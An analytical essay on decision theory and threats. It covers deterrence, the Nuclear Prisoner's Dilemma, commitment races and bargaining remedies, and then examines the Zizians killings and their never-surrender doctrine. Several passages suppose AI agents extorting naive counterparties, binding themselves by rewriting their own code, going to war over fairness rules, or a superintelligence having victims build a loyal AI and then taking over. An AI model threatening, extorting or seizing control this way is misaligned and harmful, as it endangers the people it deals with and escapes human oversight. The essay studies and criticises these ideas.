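If R is 500 and these are the only two policies available, UDT recommends retaliating even after the attack, when doing so raises the state's loss from 100 to 600. If R is 2,000, UDT recommends not retaliating, and the state should never have adopted the policy of retaliation. The result also depends on p1, which nobody can measure. With R at 500, the policy is not worth adopting if it reduces the probability of an attack only to 2 per cent, because the expected loss is then 12.

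As with blackmail, R includes harm to other people only if the state cares about that harm. Suppose that retaliating causes losses of 100 to the state and 5,000 to people elsewhere. A state that ignores those people sets R at 100 and adopts the policy. If it instead counts their losses equally with its own, R is 5,100 and the expected loss rises to 52, so it rejects the policy. The policy lowers the expected loss, as the state measures it, only if the state gives other people's losses less than 16 per cent of the weight it gives its own.

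Concern for others doesn't always rule out retaliation, though. In Kavka's Special Deterrent Situation, the retaliation does no more harm than the attack. Even if the state counts everyone equally, R is then at most equal to L, and the policy lowers the expected loss if it cuts the probability of an attack by more than half. But Kavka's description of N may conflict with that condition, because he says that the fallout might destroy the human race. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000,000, a 1 in 500 chance of it adds 2,000 to R, which is enough that the policy in the example no longer lowers the expected loss.

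The state must also compare the policy with other ways of preventing an attack. Full retaliation with R at 500 has an expected loss of 6. If Lewis's limited counterattack would add a loss of only 50, it is better than full retaliation as long as it keeps the probability of an attack below 4 per cent. A bluff, which adds no further loss if an attack occurs, is better than full retaliation as long as it keeps the probability below 6 per cent. UDT therefore favors the most destructive policy only when milder ones are much less effective at deterring attacks.

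### Telling a deterrent from a threat

Defenders of FDT and UDT usually advise people to ignore threats, yet many also want to keep deterrents. These positions are hard to reconcile if a deterrent is just a threat, because an attacker who ignores threats on principle would also ignore the promise of retaliation. Then p1 would be no lower than p0, and the state would have adopted a terrible policy without any benefit.

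Mikhail Samin restated Yudkowsky's bargaining rule in 2024. In the discussion that followed, he suggested that the other party isn't threatening you if it would do the same thing for its own sake, even with no hope of changing your choice. For example, a landlord evicts a non-paying tenant to let the rooms to someone who will pay, and a bank repossesses a house to recover its money. One reader warned that people who try to live by LDT will have a bad time if they treat "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house" as a threat, and Samin agreed.

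He also required that nobody had made the other party want the harmful act in order to influence you. Without this condition, anyone could stop a threat from counting as one by hiring a person who enjoys carrying it out. Kavka mentions that a state might give control of its missiles to people eager for revenge. They would launch because they wanted revenge, but the state chose them for the effect on its enemy, so the arrangement is still a threat by Samin's test.

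Gauthier uses nearly the same criterion. He counts something as a threat only if carrying it out would leave the person who made it worse off than not doing so. By this standard, Kavka's nuclear deterrent is a threat, since retaliating would serve none of N's aims. Lewis's counterattack is not a threat, because the commander would launch it only to disarm the enemy or end the war, and he would have reason to do this even if no one had foreseen it.

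Criminal punishment is harder to classify. Samin accepts locking up a burglar to prevent more burglaries, since that protects people whether or not the burglar expected it. He thinks that punishment meant only to discourage crime would not work on smarter agents. A reader objected that a state has reason to punish an offender anyway, as a warning to others, so a smart individual should take the law seriously. Samin replied that a society of mostly smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly rather than give in to its threats. But fairness was not part of the original test, which depended only on what the punisher would want to do anyway, and an unjust government may have strong reasons of its own to punish dissidents.

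The test can also favor the wrong person. In another of Gauthier's examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. One decides to stop contributing because he knows his neighbor needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she must. She answers that if he stops, she will stop too. The test counts only her answer as a threat, because she would be worse off without a lane, while he would save work whatever she did. If he ignores threats, he can keep exploiting her. A responder who rejects an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game also makes herself worse off, so the defense of her policy has to rest on her idea of a fair split.

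Readers of *planecrash* noticed the same difficulty. One pointed out that each side can call its own policy deterrence and the other side's a threat, and compared a robber who will blow up a bank unless he gets its money with a bank that will blow up its own branches if anyone robs them. Most people would judge the two differently on moral grounds, but decision theory gives no basis for distinguishing them because it works the same way for the robber's goals as for the bank's. Another reader proposed that the difference lies in whether the parties have compatible values, but an aggressor can easily decide that its victim's values are incompatible with its own.

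A common alternative is to call something a threat if it would make the target worse off than some normal situation, or baseline. This definition requires agreement on what is normal. If the baseline for the lane is the existing arrangement, the farmer who stops contributing departs from it first, and his neighbor is only responding. If the baseline is what each would do without any bargaining, the neighbor would maintain the lane alone, so her refusal to do so is a threat.

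Gauthier's theory of morality offers a third baseline, which is how each party would have fared if they had never interacted. This helps with the robber, since the bank would have kept its money if he had never come along, but it doesn't help when two states claim the same province. Each can say that it would have held the province peacefully if the other had not existed, and that its missiles are only meant to deter an invasion. If both refuse to yield to threats and both carry out their deterrents, neither will back down when troops cross the border.

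## Threatening to destroy everything unless the other side cooperates

The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third option to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Besides cooperating or defecting, either player can choose Nuke, which ruins them both.

### A bomb added to the prisoner's dilemma

Stuart Armstrong told an early version of the story on LessWrong and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. A baron and a countess play a prisoner's dilemma in which each also has a bomb, and setting one off is infinitely bad for both. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a later LessWrong post, puts the loss at 100 each. With that figure and Armstrong's other payoffs, the game looks like this (the baron's payoff comes first):

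| | She cooperates | She defects | She presses Nuke |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| He defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| He presses Nuke | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

The baron can foresee how the countess would respond to any rule he adopts, while she treats his rule as a fixed fact. Without the bombs, this helps them both. His best rule is to copy her move, so she cooperates and they get 3 each, whereas two ordinary players would both defect and get 1 each. With the bombs, a better rule for him is to defect if she cooperates and press Nuke if she doesn't. She then gets 0 if she cooperates and −100 otherwise, so she cooperates and he gets 5. The bombs never go off, but she gets 3 less than she would without them.

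Neither Armstrong nor the later post gives the probability of her yielding that would make the baron's threat worthwhile, but it can be calculated from the payoffs. If she yields with probability y, his threat is worth 5y − 100(1 − y) on average. This is more than the 3 he would get from mutual cooperation only if y is above 98.1 per cent, and more than the 1 he would get from mutual defection only if y is above 96.2 per cent.

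He can also make a much smaller threat. Suppose that if she doesn't cooperate, he will press Nuke with a probability of only 2 per cent and otherwise defect. If she defects, she now gets −1.02 on average, which is still worse than 0, so a countess who takes his rule as given still yields. But he loses far less if she refuses, so the threat does better for him than mutual cooperation if y is above 67 per cent. He therefore needs much less confidence that she will yield than if he threatened certain destruction.

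If both players adopt the baron's original rule, each will defect when the other cooperates and press Nuke otherwise. Neither player cooperates under this rule, so both press Nuke.

### Doing at least as well as a rock

Yudkowsky answers, in a passage the 2025 post quotes, that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock, except against opponents who want to punish particular decision algorithms and will accept a loss to do it. Behaving like a rock is easy, so an agent that does worse than a rock should copy it.

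A rock with "Defect" written on it can't respond to threats, so threatening it is pointless. Its opponent also defects, and each side gets 1. The countess, who can respond, gets 0. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent gains from being able to accept offers that benefit both sides, but not from being able to give in to threats. He has in mind two programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say.

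| Target's policy | Best reply from a player who foresees it | His payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate when threatened | Threaten | 5 | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate only with those who cooperate, and ignore threats | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

Derek Parfit gave similar advice in 1984. He argued that people whose dispositions are visible to everyone should become "threat-ignorers" to avoid being enslaved by people who always carry out their threats. In his example, he is a slave on a desert island because his captor keeps threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both. Once he visibly becomes a threat-ignorer, the captor has no reason to threaten him, and he is free. Then the captor forgets this and demands a coconut under the same threat. Parfit refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational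 to refuse the coconut, since refusing was disastrous for him and did nobody any good. Schwarz later made the same objection to refusing a blackmailer.

Yudkowsky's argument allows for sometimes giving in to threats. By the rule he proposed for the Ultimatum Game, the countess could give in to the baron's full threat about 98 per cent of the time, and he would still do no better than by cooperating. If he threatened her anyway, she would lose about 2 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. Against the smaller threat, she would have to refuse about a third of the time. As with blackmail, this works only if the baron can accurately judge how likely she is to refuse.

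### A threatener who destroys rocks too

The 2025 post considers a threatener who has a good reason to attack rocks as well. By destroying a few, he shows everyone that turning yourself into a rock brings no advantage. He accepts the occasional loss because he wants his other victims to keep believing that surrender is their best option. He has in effect become a rock himself, one that is always aggressive. The game is now Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The post asks whether an LDT agent would crash into such an opponent or do the sensible thing and swerve.

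The policy benefits the threatener only if few of his victims refuse to yield. If a share f of them refuse, he averages 5 − 105f. This is less than he would get from mutual cooperation if f is above 1.9 per cent, and less than from mutual defection if f is above 3.8 per cent. When almost everyone yields, he can keep destroying the few who refuse, and no single victim gains by joining them. But if 4 per cent of victims would refuse, a threatener who foresaw this would not adopt the policy.

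A victim who considers only her own choice will therefore yield when most others do. An LDT agent also considers everyone whose choice depends on the same computation as hers. If these people make up more than 4 per cent of the threatener's victims, they can make his policy unprofitable by all refusing. If she is the only one who reasons this way, refusing gets her killed and his policy remains profitable.

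Soares discusses a similar case in an imaginary dialogue about humans threatening a powerful AI. He thinks an LDT agent might give in to someone who would carry out a threat even knowing that doing so would achieve nothing. But the agent would give in only if this didn't tempt others to damage their own reasoning, hide the evidence and ask for the same concession. Soares expects that it would tempt them, so the agent refuses. He adds that anyone who defends a threat by saying it might work has already lost, because the threat then depends on how the target will respond.

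By this test, an LDT agent should refuse the threatener in the 2025 post, since he destroys rocks only because other victims will yield. But refusing doesn't save the agent if he has already committed to carrying out his threat. Whether refusing is a good policy depends on how many threateners are like him. Suppose a share m of them will attack anyone who refuses, while the rest will cooperate with an agent who ignores threats. Always yielding gives the agent 0, so refusing is better only if m is below 2.9 per cent. Soares offers only a strong guess that the real mixture of agents favors refusing.

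The objection also has a more general form. The target refuses because threateners who foresee this will leave her alone, and the threatener destroys rocks because targets who foresee this will surrender. Each holds their own policy fixed and expects the other to adapt, so an argument for ignoring threats is equally an argument for ignoring refusals. The payoffs hardly favor either side, since he needs to be about 98 per cent sure that she will adapt and she needs to be about 97 per cent sure that he will. Even Parfit's slave depended on his captor's foolish failure to threaten to ignore any such change in the slave's disposition.

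DiGiovanni (2023) makes the same criticism of fair bargaining in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Committing to reject unfair demands works if the other side chooses the best response to your policy. But you refuse to choose your policy as a response to theirs because you fear they would exploit you, and they may refuse for the same reason. He also doubts that all capable agents will come to bargain in the same way. Two agents can accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other.

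DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. This is a good reason to expect threats to be uncommon, but it doesn't settle how a target should respond to one.

### Racing to commit first

If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to bind itself early. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, calls the result a commitment race. He describes agents who choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to anyone who has already committed to a threat. Who moves first depends on who adapts to whom, not on who acts earlier. A player who decides before working out what her opponent will do has in this sense moved first, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought carefully.

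The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that each player must decide in advance whether to threaten or to yield, and that two players who are both willing to yield will cooperate:

| | She yields | She threatens |
|---|---|---|
| He yields | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| He threatens | 5, 0 | −100, −100 |

Threatening has a higher expected value than yielding for a player who puts the probability that the other will threaten below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If both players put it at 1 per cent, each expects 3.95 from threatening and 2.97 from yielding. Both therefore threaten, and they destroy each other even though neither miscalculated. DiGiovanni points out that being updateless does not prevent this. Two updateless agents who won't let their demands depend on each other's are in the same position as two players of Chicken who can't see each other's moves.

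LDT does help if the players are alike. Two agents who know that they run the same decision procedure will compare 3 with −100, and neither will threaten. Even a small chance that the players are alike may be enough. If an agent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that her opponent's choice will mirror hers, and that he will otherwise yield, then threatening is worth slightly less to her than yielding. A CDT agent would ignore this kind of dependence, so LDT has an advantage here, but only for agents with good reason to think their opponents may reason as they do.

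Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, traces the difficulty to a trade-off. A player who waits to see what her opponent does can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will be aggressive. If she ignores his behavior, he can't manipulate her, but they may crash. Even thinking about what he is likely to do can tell her something she would rather not be influenced by. Soto quotes Abram Demski's description of the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Learning everything and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because her opponent can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she gains nothing from having learned it.

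Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information, because it responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that it can learn anything, but said it has to decide in advance which information it will let affect its actions, and agents with different priors will decide this differently. Soto's point seems right for threats. The two players who each put the probability at 1 per cent could read each other's code after committing, and they would still press the button.

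Commitment races can also lead to conflict between agents who don't want to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that commit themselves to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from an agreement, would give. The other uses a rival formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, disagree about what is fair, and go to war. Kokotajlo worries about AI in particular because a program could bind itself simply by altering its own code. But one reader had seen something similar among people, including some who were trying to live by this sort of theory. Groups with slightly different principles had each decided that the other had broken the rules and must be punished.

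Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who behave foolishly when an opponent seems to have committed himself. Under his rule for the Ultimatum Game, an opponent who demanded more than a fair share would gain nothing by committing first. Another reader pointed out that an opponent can apply the same trick to the idea of fairness itself, by punishing Yudkowsky for having the wrong one until he is better off adopting another. Wei Dai, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky granted that he did not know how to resolve a basic problem here. He had been describing what a solution should look like but could not derive one from first principles.

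### Proposed remedies

One suggestion is for agents to commit to a procedure instead of a demand. When two of them meet, they would first agree on the facts and then apply a bargaining formula that both accept. Kokotajlo thought this reasonable but was wary of it, because earlier commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous. Agents also have to choose the formula and the exceptions in advance. While considering exceptions, an agent may realize that some opponents will threaten her whatever she does, and make an exception that lets them win.

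In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a method for honest disagreements about fairness, in which both players accept slightly worse deals until they can agree. This method could also serve as a fallback. DiGiovanni objects that a player may refuse to take part. He imagines that Clippy, an AI with hostile goals, is confident that a friendly AI will back down rather than go to war. If Clippy accepts the procedure, the friendly AI no longer has to fear war and may demand more. Clippy therefore prefers to refuse, so that war remains possible. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard.

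A more ambitious idea is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to the game that leaves nobody worse off whatever the players would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines it for players who each submit a program to play on their behalf. Let p be the pair of programs they would have submitted, f(p) the pair that replaces it, and U the payoffs to both players. The change f is a safe Pareto improvement if

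U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p

and at least one player does strictly better for some p. The players don't have to agree on who should get the larger share, because the change is at least as good for both of them under every pair of programs.

Suppose the baron and the countess agree that whenever both would have threatened, an umpire will fine them 5 each instead of letting the bombs go off. Each then loses 5 instead of 100, and the other payoffs stay the same. The smaller loss may lead them to threaten more often, which can leave them worse off. If each knows how often the other threatens, the original game is in balance when each threatens once in 51 games, and they average 2.94. With a loss of only 5, each threatens two times in seven and they average 2.14. The agreement is a safe improvement only if they keep behaving exactly as if they were risking 100. Their average then rises slightly,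 to 2.98, because a fine replaces the occasional explosion.

One way to keep behavior the same is to give an agent a surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that acts for its owner and cares as much about preventing a harmless event as about preventing a real loss. For example, an agent that guards a warehouse might mind the deletion of a worthless file exactly as much as a fire. An extortionist could then threaten the file and get the same concessions as before. If the agent refused and he carried out the threat, the warehouse would be unharmed. He is no worse off, so he has no reason to resist this arrangement, though he would have reason to resist a vow never to give in. But unless he believes that the agent cares about the file, he will keep threatening the warehouse.

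These methods make failed threats less destructive without making extortion less profitable. A countess who always yields still gets 0, because her surrender never triggers the umpire's fine. DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements the most promising candidate for solving bargaining problems, but says they are not certain to work. They do weaken one possible excuse for threatening real destruction. If a threatener could get the same concession by threatening something harmless, his need to bargain doesn't justify endangering anyone.

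### Threatening those who yield

Soares wrote his dialogue to correct the belief that LDT agents are naturally kind to one another. They cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. An LDT agent playing a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock marked "Cooperate" will defect, and with Armstrong's payoffs it gets 5 instead of 3.

Soares describes one exception. Suppose 10 per cent of an agent's possible opponents are such rocks, and the other 90 per cent cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with a rock. With these payoffs, an agent that exploits the rocks gets 1.4 on average, because everyone else defects against it, while one that cooperates gets 3, so the agent should cooperate with the rocks. But this holds only if at least half of its opponents punish exploiters in this way, and Soares thinks few do in reality.

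His reasoning about defection also applies to threats. A baron gets 3 by cooperating with a countess who always yields and 5 by threatening her. Kokotajlo says that an updateless agent will be a bully if it expects to meet cowards who can foresee its demands. He adds that it will also be a coward, giving in to any commitments that it already expected others to have made when it chose its policy. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his account of the game that a player can use the button to extort cooperation from "a naive counterparty" and then defect. His advice explains why targets should not be naive, but it gives the threatener no reason not to threaten those who are.

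So a selfish LDT agent should threaten people who give in to threats, if it can identify them reliably enough and will not suffer for it later. A CDT agent that could bind itself would do the same. But as with retaliation, an LDT agent may have to carry out a failed threat even if it never bound itself.

The main restraint is the likely reaction of others. Kokotajlo points out that many agents have defenses against bullies, such as anger or a strong sense of fairness, and that bullying them leads to damaging fights. Others may also join forces against a known bully. He adds that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. Dai, who is less reassured, replies that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent rebellions, but a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI loyal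 to it and then let that AI take over.

A threatener can also have reason to hold back if he cares about the other side's payoff. If the baron gives the countess's payoff a weight w relative to his own, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to him and a successful threat is worth 5. He should leave her alone if w is above two-thirds, even if he is certain that she would yield. An impartial baron, for whom w is 1, would never threaten her, because even a successful threat reduces their total payoff from 6 to 5.

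Impartial goals don't always rule out threats, though. Suppose an agent can stop a factory owner from poisoning a river only by threatening an enormous disaster. Stopping would make the owner worse off by 3 units and other people better off by 30, while the disaster would make everyone worse off by a total of 10,000. An impartial agent should then make the threat if she is more than 99.7 per cent sure that he will yield. Someone who thinks it is wrong to stake bystanders' lives on another person's surrender will reject her policy no matter how sure she is.

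## The Zizians and the doctrine of never surrendering

American investigators have linked the small circle around Ziz LaSota to six violent deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. The people concerned reject the name Zizians, say they have no clear leader, and deny being a group.

LaSota studied computer engineering in Alaska and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, hoping to join the rationalist community, a movement around LessWrong concerned with clear thinking and the dangers of AI. She fell out with two of its institutions: the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. In 2019 she and three others protested at a CFAR reunion. An emergency call led the police to believe, wrongly, that the protesters were armed, and officers came in force and arrested all four.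 Some of her circle had been living on boats and later moved into trailers and converted trucks on land owned by Curtis Lind in Vallejo, California.

### The deaths and the court cases

The six deaths happened in four incidents:

| Date and place | Who died | What happened | Whom prosecutors charge with murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo | Emma Borhanian | Lind shot her while several people were attacking him, by his account | Two of the alleged attackers |
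| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Someone shot them in their home | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko |
| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | Curtis Lind | Someone stabbed him outside his property | A 22-year-old data scientist |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt | They died in a shootout during a traffic stop | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's death |

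Borhanian and Bauckholt belonged to the circle. Lind, who was 80, said his attackers had called him to fix a water leak. They stabbed him dozens of times, and he lost sight in one eye. California charged two of them with Borhanian's murder, because its law can hold people responsible for a death that their own crime provokes. According to the Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims*, a judge suspended the case against one of the two, Suri Dao, after defense lawyers claimed Dao was not competent to stand trial. The trial is now due to start in January 2027. Lind would have been an important witness, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying.

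According to VTDigger (2026), the Pennsylvania prosecutor Tanner Rouse charged Michelle Zajko in June 2026 after an investigation of more than three years. He admitted he had no "smoking gun". He is certain she was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths, but not that she fired the shots, and he believes she had accomplices he cannot yet name. A year earlier, in a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Zajko had denied any part in the killings. "My friends and I aren't a murder cult," she wrote, and she accused the press of lying to the public.

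Maland was a US Border Patrol agent. Prosecutors say that Youngblut fired at least two shots during the stop and that Bauckholt tried to draw a gun. Youngblut pleaded not guilty (WBUR, *Zizians group member pleads not guilty to murder and other charges*, 2025), and the government is seeking the death penalty. In a court filing quoted in *‘Substantial concerns’* (Keays, 2026), her lawyers question the "accuracy and forthrightness" of what officers have said. By then they had waited 18 months for the prosecution's evidence, and *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that they feared recordings on officers' private phones might disappear. In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in more than a year.

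LaSota does not face a murder charge. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and Daniel Blank, and she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing firearms while a fugitive. Her lawyer asked for a competency assessment in March 2026. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven people had cases pending in three states. None of the murder cases has reached a verdict.

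### The argument against surrender

The warning site *The Zizians* has the fullest account of the doctrine that surrender is never right, but the account is hostile. Its pseudonymous author wants to stop people from joining LaSota and calls her a "master manipulator". The site is not always reliable. For example, it reports five protesters at the CFAR reunion, but the fifth seems to have been a maintenance worker. Still, the author wrote down their understanding of the doctrine before anyone had died in Vallejo, so the account cannot have been written to explain the killings.

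*The Zizians* compresses the reasoning into a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Someone who tries to extract a surrender from you does so because he expects it to work.
2. If you give in, you are choosing a strategy that invites people to coerce you.
3. If your strategy is to fight bitterly, coercing you costs more than it is worth, and people who can foresee this will not try.
4. Therefore you should fight, even when someone is already trying.

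According to the site, the circle called this "nosell" and "collapse the timeline". The second phrase presumably means that refusing removes the course of events in which the coercion happens, much as an FDT agent refuses a perfect blackmailer so that he never writes to her. The first three steps could come from any defense of refusing blackmail. The site's author grants that this is often a valid way to think, but objects that LaSota and her friends applied it to every conflict without asking which side was stronger. He warned that someone who can't make a fight damaging enough to deter her opponent will end up in jail or dead.

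His only example is the protest at the reunion, where witnesses said the protesters screamed at the police who surrounded them. He thinks the doctrine probably played a part but admits he is speculating about their motives. People may also scream from fear or anger when armed officers surround them by mistake. The protesters later sued the county for wrongful arrest and excessive force, and a court dismissed the suit.

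The passages of LaSota's blog that the site reproduces are about ethics, not surrender, so the evidence for this version of the doctrine is a critic's account. But the circle's quarrel with MIRI fits that account. Its members accused the institute, without proving it, of using donors' money to pay off a former staff member who had made allegations against its leaders. To someone who thinks yielding to blackmail is always irrational, such a payment would mean that the people who developed the theory had betrayed it.

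### Landlords, police and predictions

FDT recommends defiance only when the other side's behavior depends on what the agent's decision procedure would do. A blackmailer who studies his victim before writing to her meets this condition. It is much less clear that anyone in Vallejo or Vermont met it.

Lind let members of the circle live on his land. During the pandemic they allegedly stopped paying rent and put locks on trailers he meant for other tenants, and he sued them for the money. He wanted his rent and the use of his property, and he would have had the same reason to sue tenants who were certain to resist. Nothing suggests that he sued because he expected these tenants to give in. The lawsuit was therefore not a threat by the test that separates threats from acts the other party would want to carry out anyway.

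Members of the circle describe themselves as anarchists, and an anarchist may reply that nobody has a right to own land and exclude other people from it. On this view, the proper baseline is a world in which the members live on the land undisturbed, and an eviction makes them worse off than that. But even if this claim about entitlement is correct, it doesn't make the landlord's decision depend on a forecast of whether they will fight. Without that dependence, FDT gives them no reason to fight that CDT doesn't also give.

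If Lind made any forecast, he made it earlier, when he let his tenants move in. A landlord who accepts a tenant usually expects her to pay, so she is in much the same position as the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose a home is worth $20,000 a year to her and the rent is $12,000. The landlord judges applicants correctly 90 per cent of the time and accepts only those he expects to pay. An applicant who would pay gains $7,200 on average, and one who would not gains $2,000, even if nobody ever takes her to court. With this rent and value, FDT advises paying whenever the landlord is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, but they show that FDT can recommend the opposite of what the doctrine was supposed to justify. The tenant owes money for something she has already received, and a general policy of refusing demands makes it harder for her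 to find anywhere to live.

As far as anyone knows, the police did not predict the circle's policy either. At the reunion, they were responding to a false report of weapons. In Vermont, a hotel employee contacted the authorities after seeing two guests in black tactical clothing, one with an apparent firearm in a holster. Federal agents then watched Bauckholt and Youngblut on and off for nearly a week. Maland stopped their car for an immigration check because a government database wrongly showed that Bauckholt's visa had expired.

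The doctrine assumes that people leave you alone if you look ready to fight. Here the signs of readiness seem to have drawn attention. Something similar happened in Vallejo, where Lind began to carry a pistol after one of the tenants allegedly brandished a knife at him. He had it with him on the day of the attack. Defiance made the bad situation more likely, and a harsh policy that does this and also makes the situation worse can't be better than a mild one.

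Suppose, more generously, that officers carry on in 98 out of 100 cases against people who would comply and in 95 out of 100 against people who would fight. If complying means a loss of 1 and fighting a loss of 100, the average loss is 0.98 for someone who would comply and 95 for someone who would fight. Fighting would be the better policy only if officers backed away from more than 99 in 100 of the people prepared to fight them.

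They have good reason not to do this. Officials sometimes leave armed people alone to avoid bloodshed, but a police force that always did so would teach everyone else to arm themselves. The force can therefore apply the doctrine's four steps too and conclude that it must never surrender to people who resist arrest. Neither side then has a reason to give way, as in a commitment race, but the police have far more weapons and announced their policy long ago. The site's author made the same point when he complained that the circle ignored differences in power.

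Courts similarly issue warrants for almost everyone who fails to appear, without having to guess at the defendant's character. After LaSota's arrest in Pennsylvania in January 2023, a judge released her on bail that she didn't have to pay in advance. She failed to appear that December, whatever her reasons, and the court issued a warrant. She now faces a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison.

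### Who bears the cost

Even if defiance had deterred people, it would be justified only if its results were good according to the agent's own goals, including avoiding harm to others to the extent that she cares about them. LaSota says she cares about a great many others. In a passage from her blog quoted in *The Zizians*, she recalls killing four ants in a bathtub so she could shower before work. She didn't know whether ants have feelings, but she treated the decision as if it meant the deaths of four people. She concluded that smelling bad at work might do more harm than that, because of "big numbers and the fate of the world and stuff".

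Someone who weighs up four ants in this way can hardly ignore an elderly landlord. If his life counts as much as anyone's, a policy of violent resistance has to meet a stricter condition than one that risks only the agent's safety. The passage also shows how she might get around this. If the future could contain a thousand trillion lives, an act that improves its chances by one part in a hundred trillion is worth ten lives on average, so almost any harm to the people nearby looks small.

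However, nobody can estimate such a tiny effect, or even tell whether it is positive. Killing somebody might just as easily turn the public against animal rights and work on AI safety, and then the same enormous stakes would be a reason not to kill. The calculation also has nothing to do with FDT, since a CDT agent who believes that the fate of the world depends on her shower will make the same choice about the ants.

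The argument must also show that what is rational for an agent with good goals is morally permissible. Almost no one outside the circle would accept that step for these killings. Lind did nothing worse than ask for his rent and defend himself, and a person who believes in rights would say that he kept his right to life even if a policy of attacking landlords worked well.

### How many of the killings the doctrine could explain

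The doctrine is that people should not give in to pressure. Only two of the four incidents resemble a response to pressure. In November 2022 Lind was trying to recover his rent, and in January 2025 a Border Patrol agent stopped a car. In both cases, the survivors disagree about what happened or have yet to give their accounts in court.

The other killings look different. If somebody murdered Lind to stop him from testifying, as prosecutors allege, the motive was an ordinary causal one that didn't depend on any policy or prediction. Nobody has said that the Zajkos were demanding anything from their estranged daughter. Rouse told reporters that it was difficult to say what the "tipping point" had been. VTDigger reports that it is still unclear what Youngblut was doing in Vermont.

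The link between decision theory and the killings is therefore an inference. It assumes that the beliefs critics attribute to the circle led to the acts its members allegedly committed. The trials may produce better evidence, such as messages or testimony about what people were thinking, but none of the charges requires prosecutors to prove what anyone believed about decision theory.

### Four explanations

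LessWrong readers discussed the case in a thread on 31 January 2025, two weeks after Lind's death. People who have since tried to explain the violence, and some who had written about the circle earlier, have offered four kinds of explanation, which differ mainly in how much they blame the theory.

The first view is that the theory itself is dangerous. The LessWrong writer on quantum suicide comes closest to this view, with reservations. It has some merit, because FDT does tell an agent to refuse a demand even after refusal has become disastrous for her. An agent who takes this seriously has learned to distrust the thought that she would be better off giving in, a thought that often saves people's lives.

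But many people have read about these theories since Wei Dai described UDT in 2009, and investigators have linked only this handful to any killing. One of the four protesters from 2019 says they cut off contact with the other three in 2022, before the attack on Lind, and nobody has connected that person with any of the deaths. This single case is weak evidence that exposure to the ideas was not enough to make someone kill.

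The second explanation is that the circle followed a distorted version of the theory. Eli Tyre, who writes on LessWrong, calls it "warped", and the warning site's author largely agrees, since he accepts the reasoning about coercion but not its use in every conflict. Comparing the doctrine with FDT supports this explanation. An agent following FDT considers how strongly the other side's behavior depends on the agent's policy and how harmful a fight would be, while the doctrine as the site describes it ignores both. In the Ultimatum Game, a responder following Yudkowsky's rule even accepts most unfair offers.

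A person who wrongly believes that the police can read her character and will respond to it is making a factual mistake, but FDT lacks a method that would help her discover it. A doctrine of total defiance is also easier to remember and more flattering than a comparison of two probabilities. If this error is common among people who learn FDT from its most dramatic examples, the theory is harder to use safely than CDT, even if FDT is correct.

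A third explanation emphasises moral beliefs. According to *The Zizians*, LaSota taught that each hemisphere of the brain is a separate person with its own "core", which is either good or "nongood" and can never change. About 95 per cent of people supposedly have no good core, about 5 per cent have one, and a quarter of one per cent have two. These figures aren't quite consistent. If each hemisphere had an independent 5 per cent chance of being good, more than 9 per cent of people would have exactly one good core. According to the site, LaSota placed herself in the group with two.

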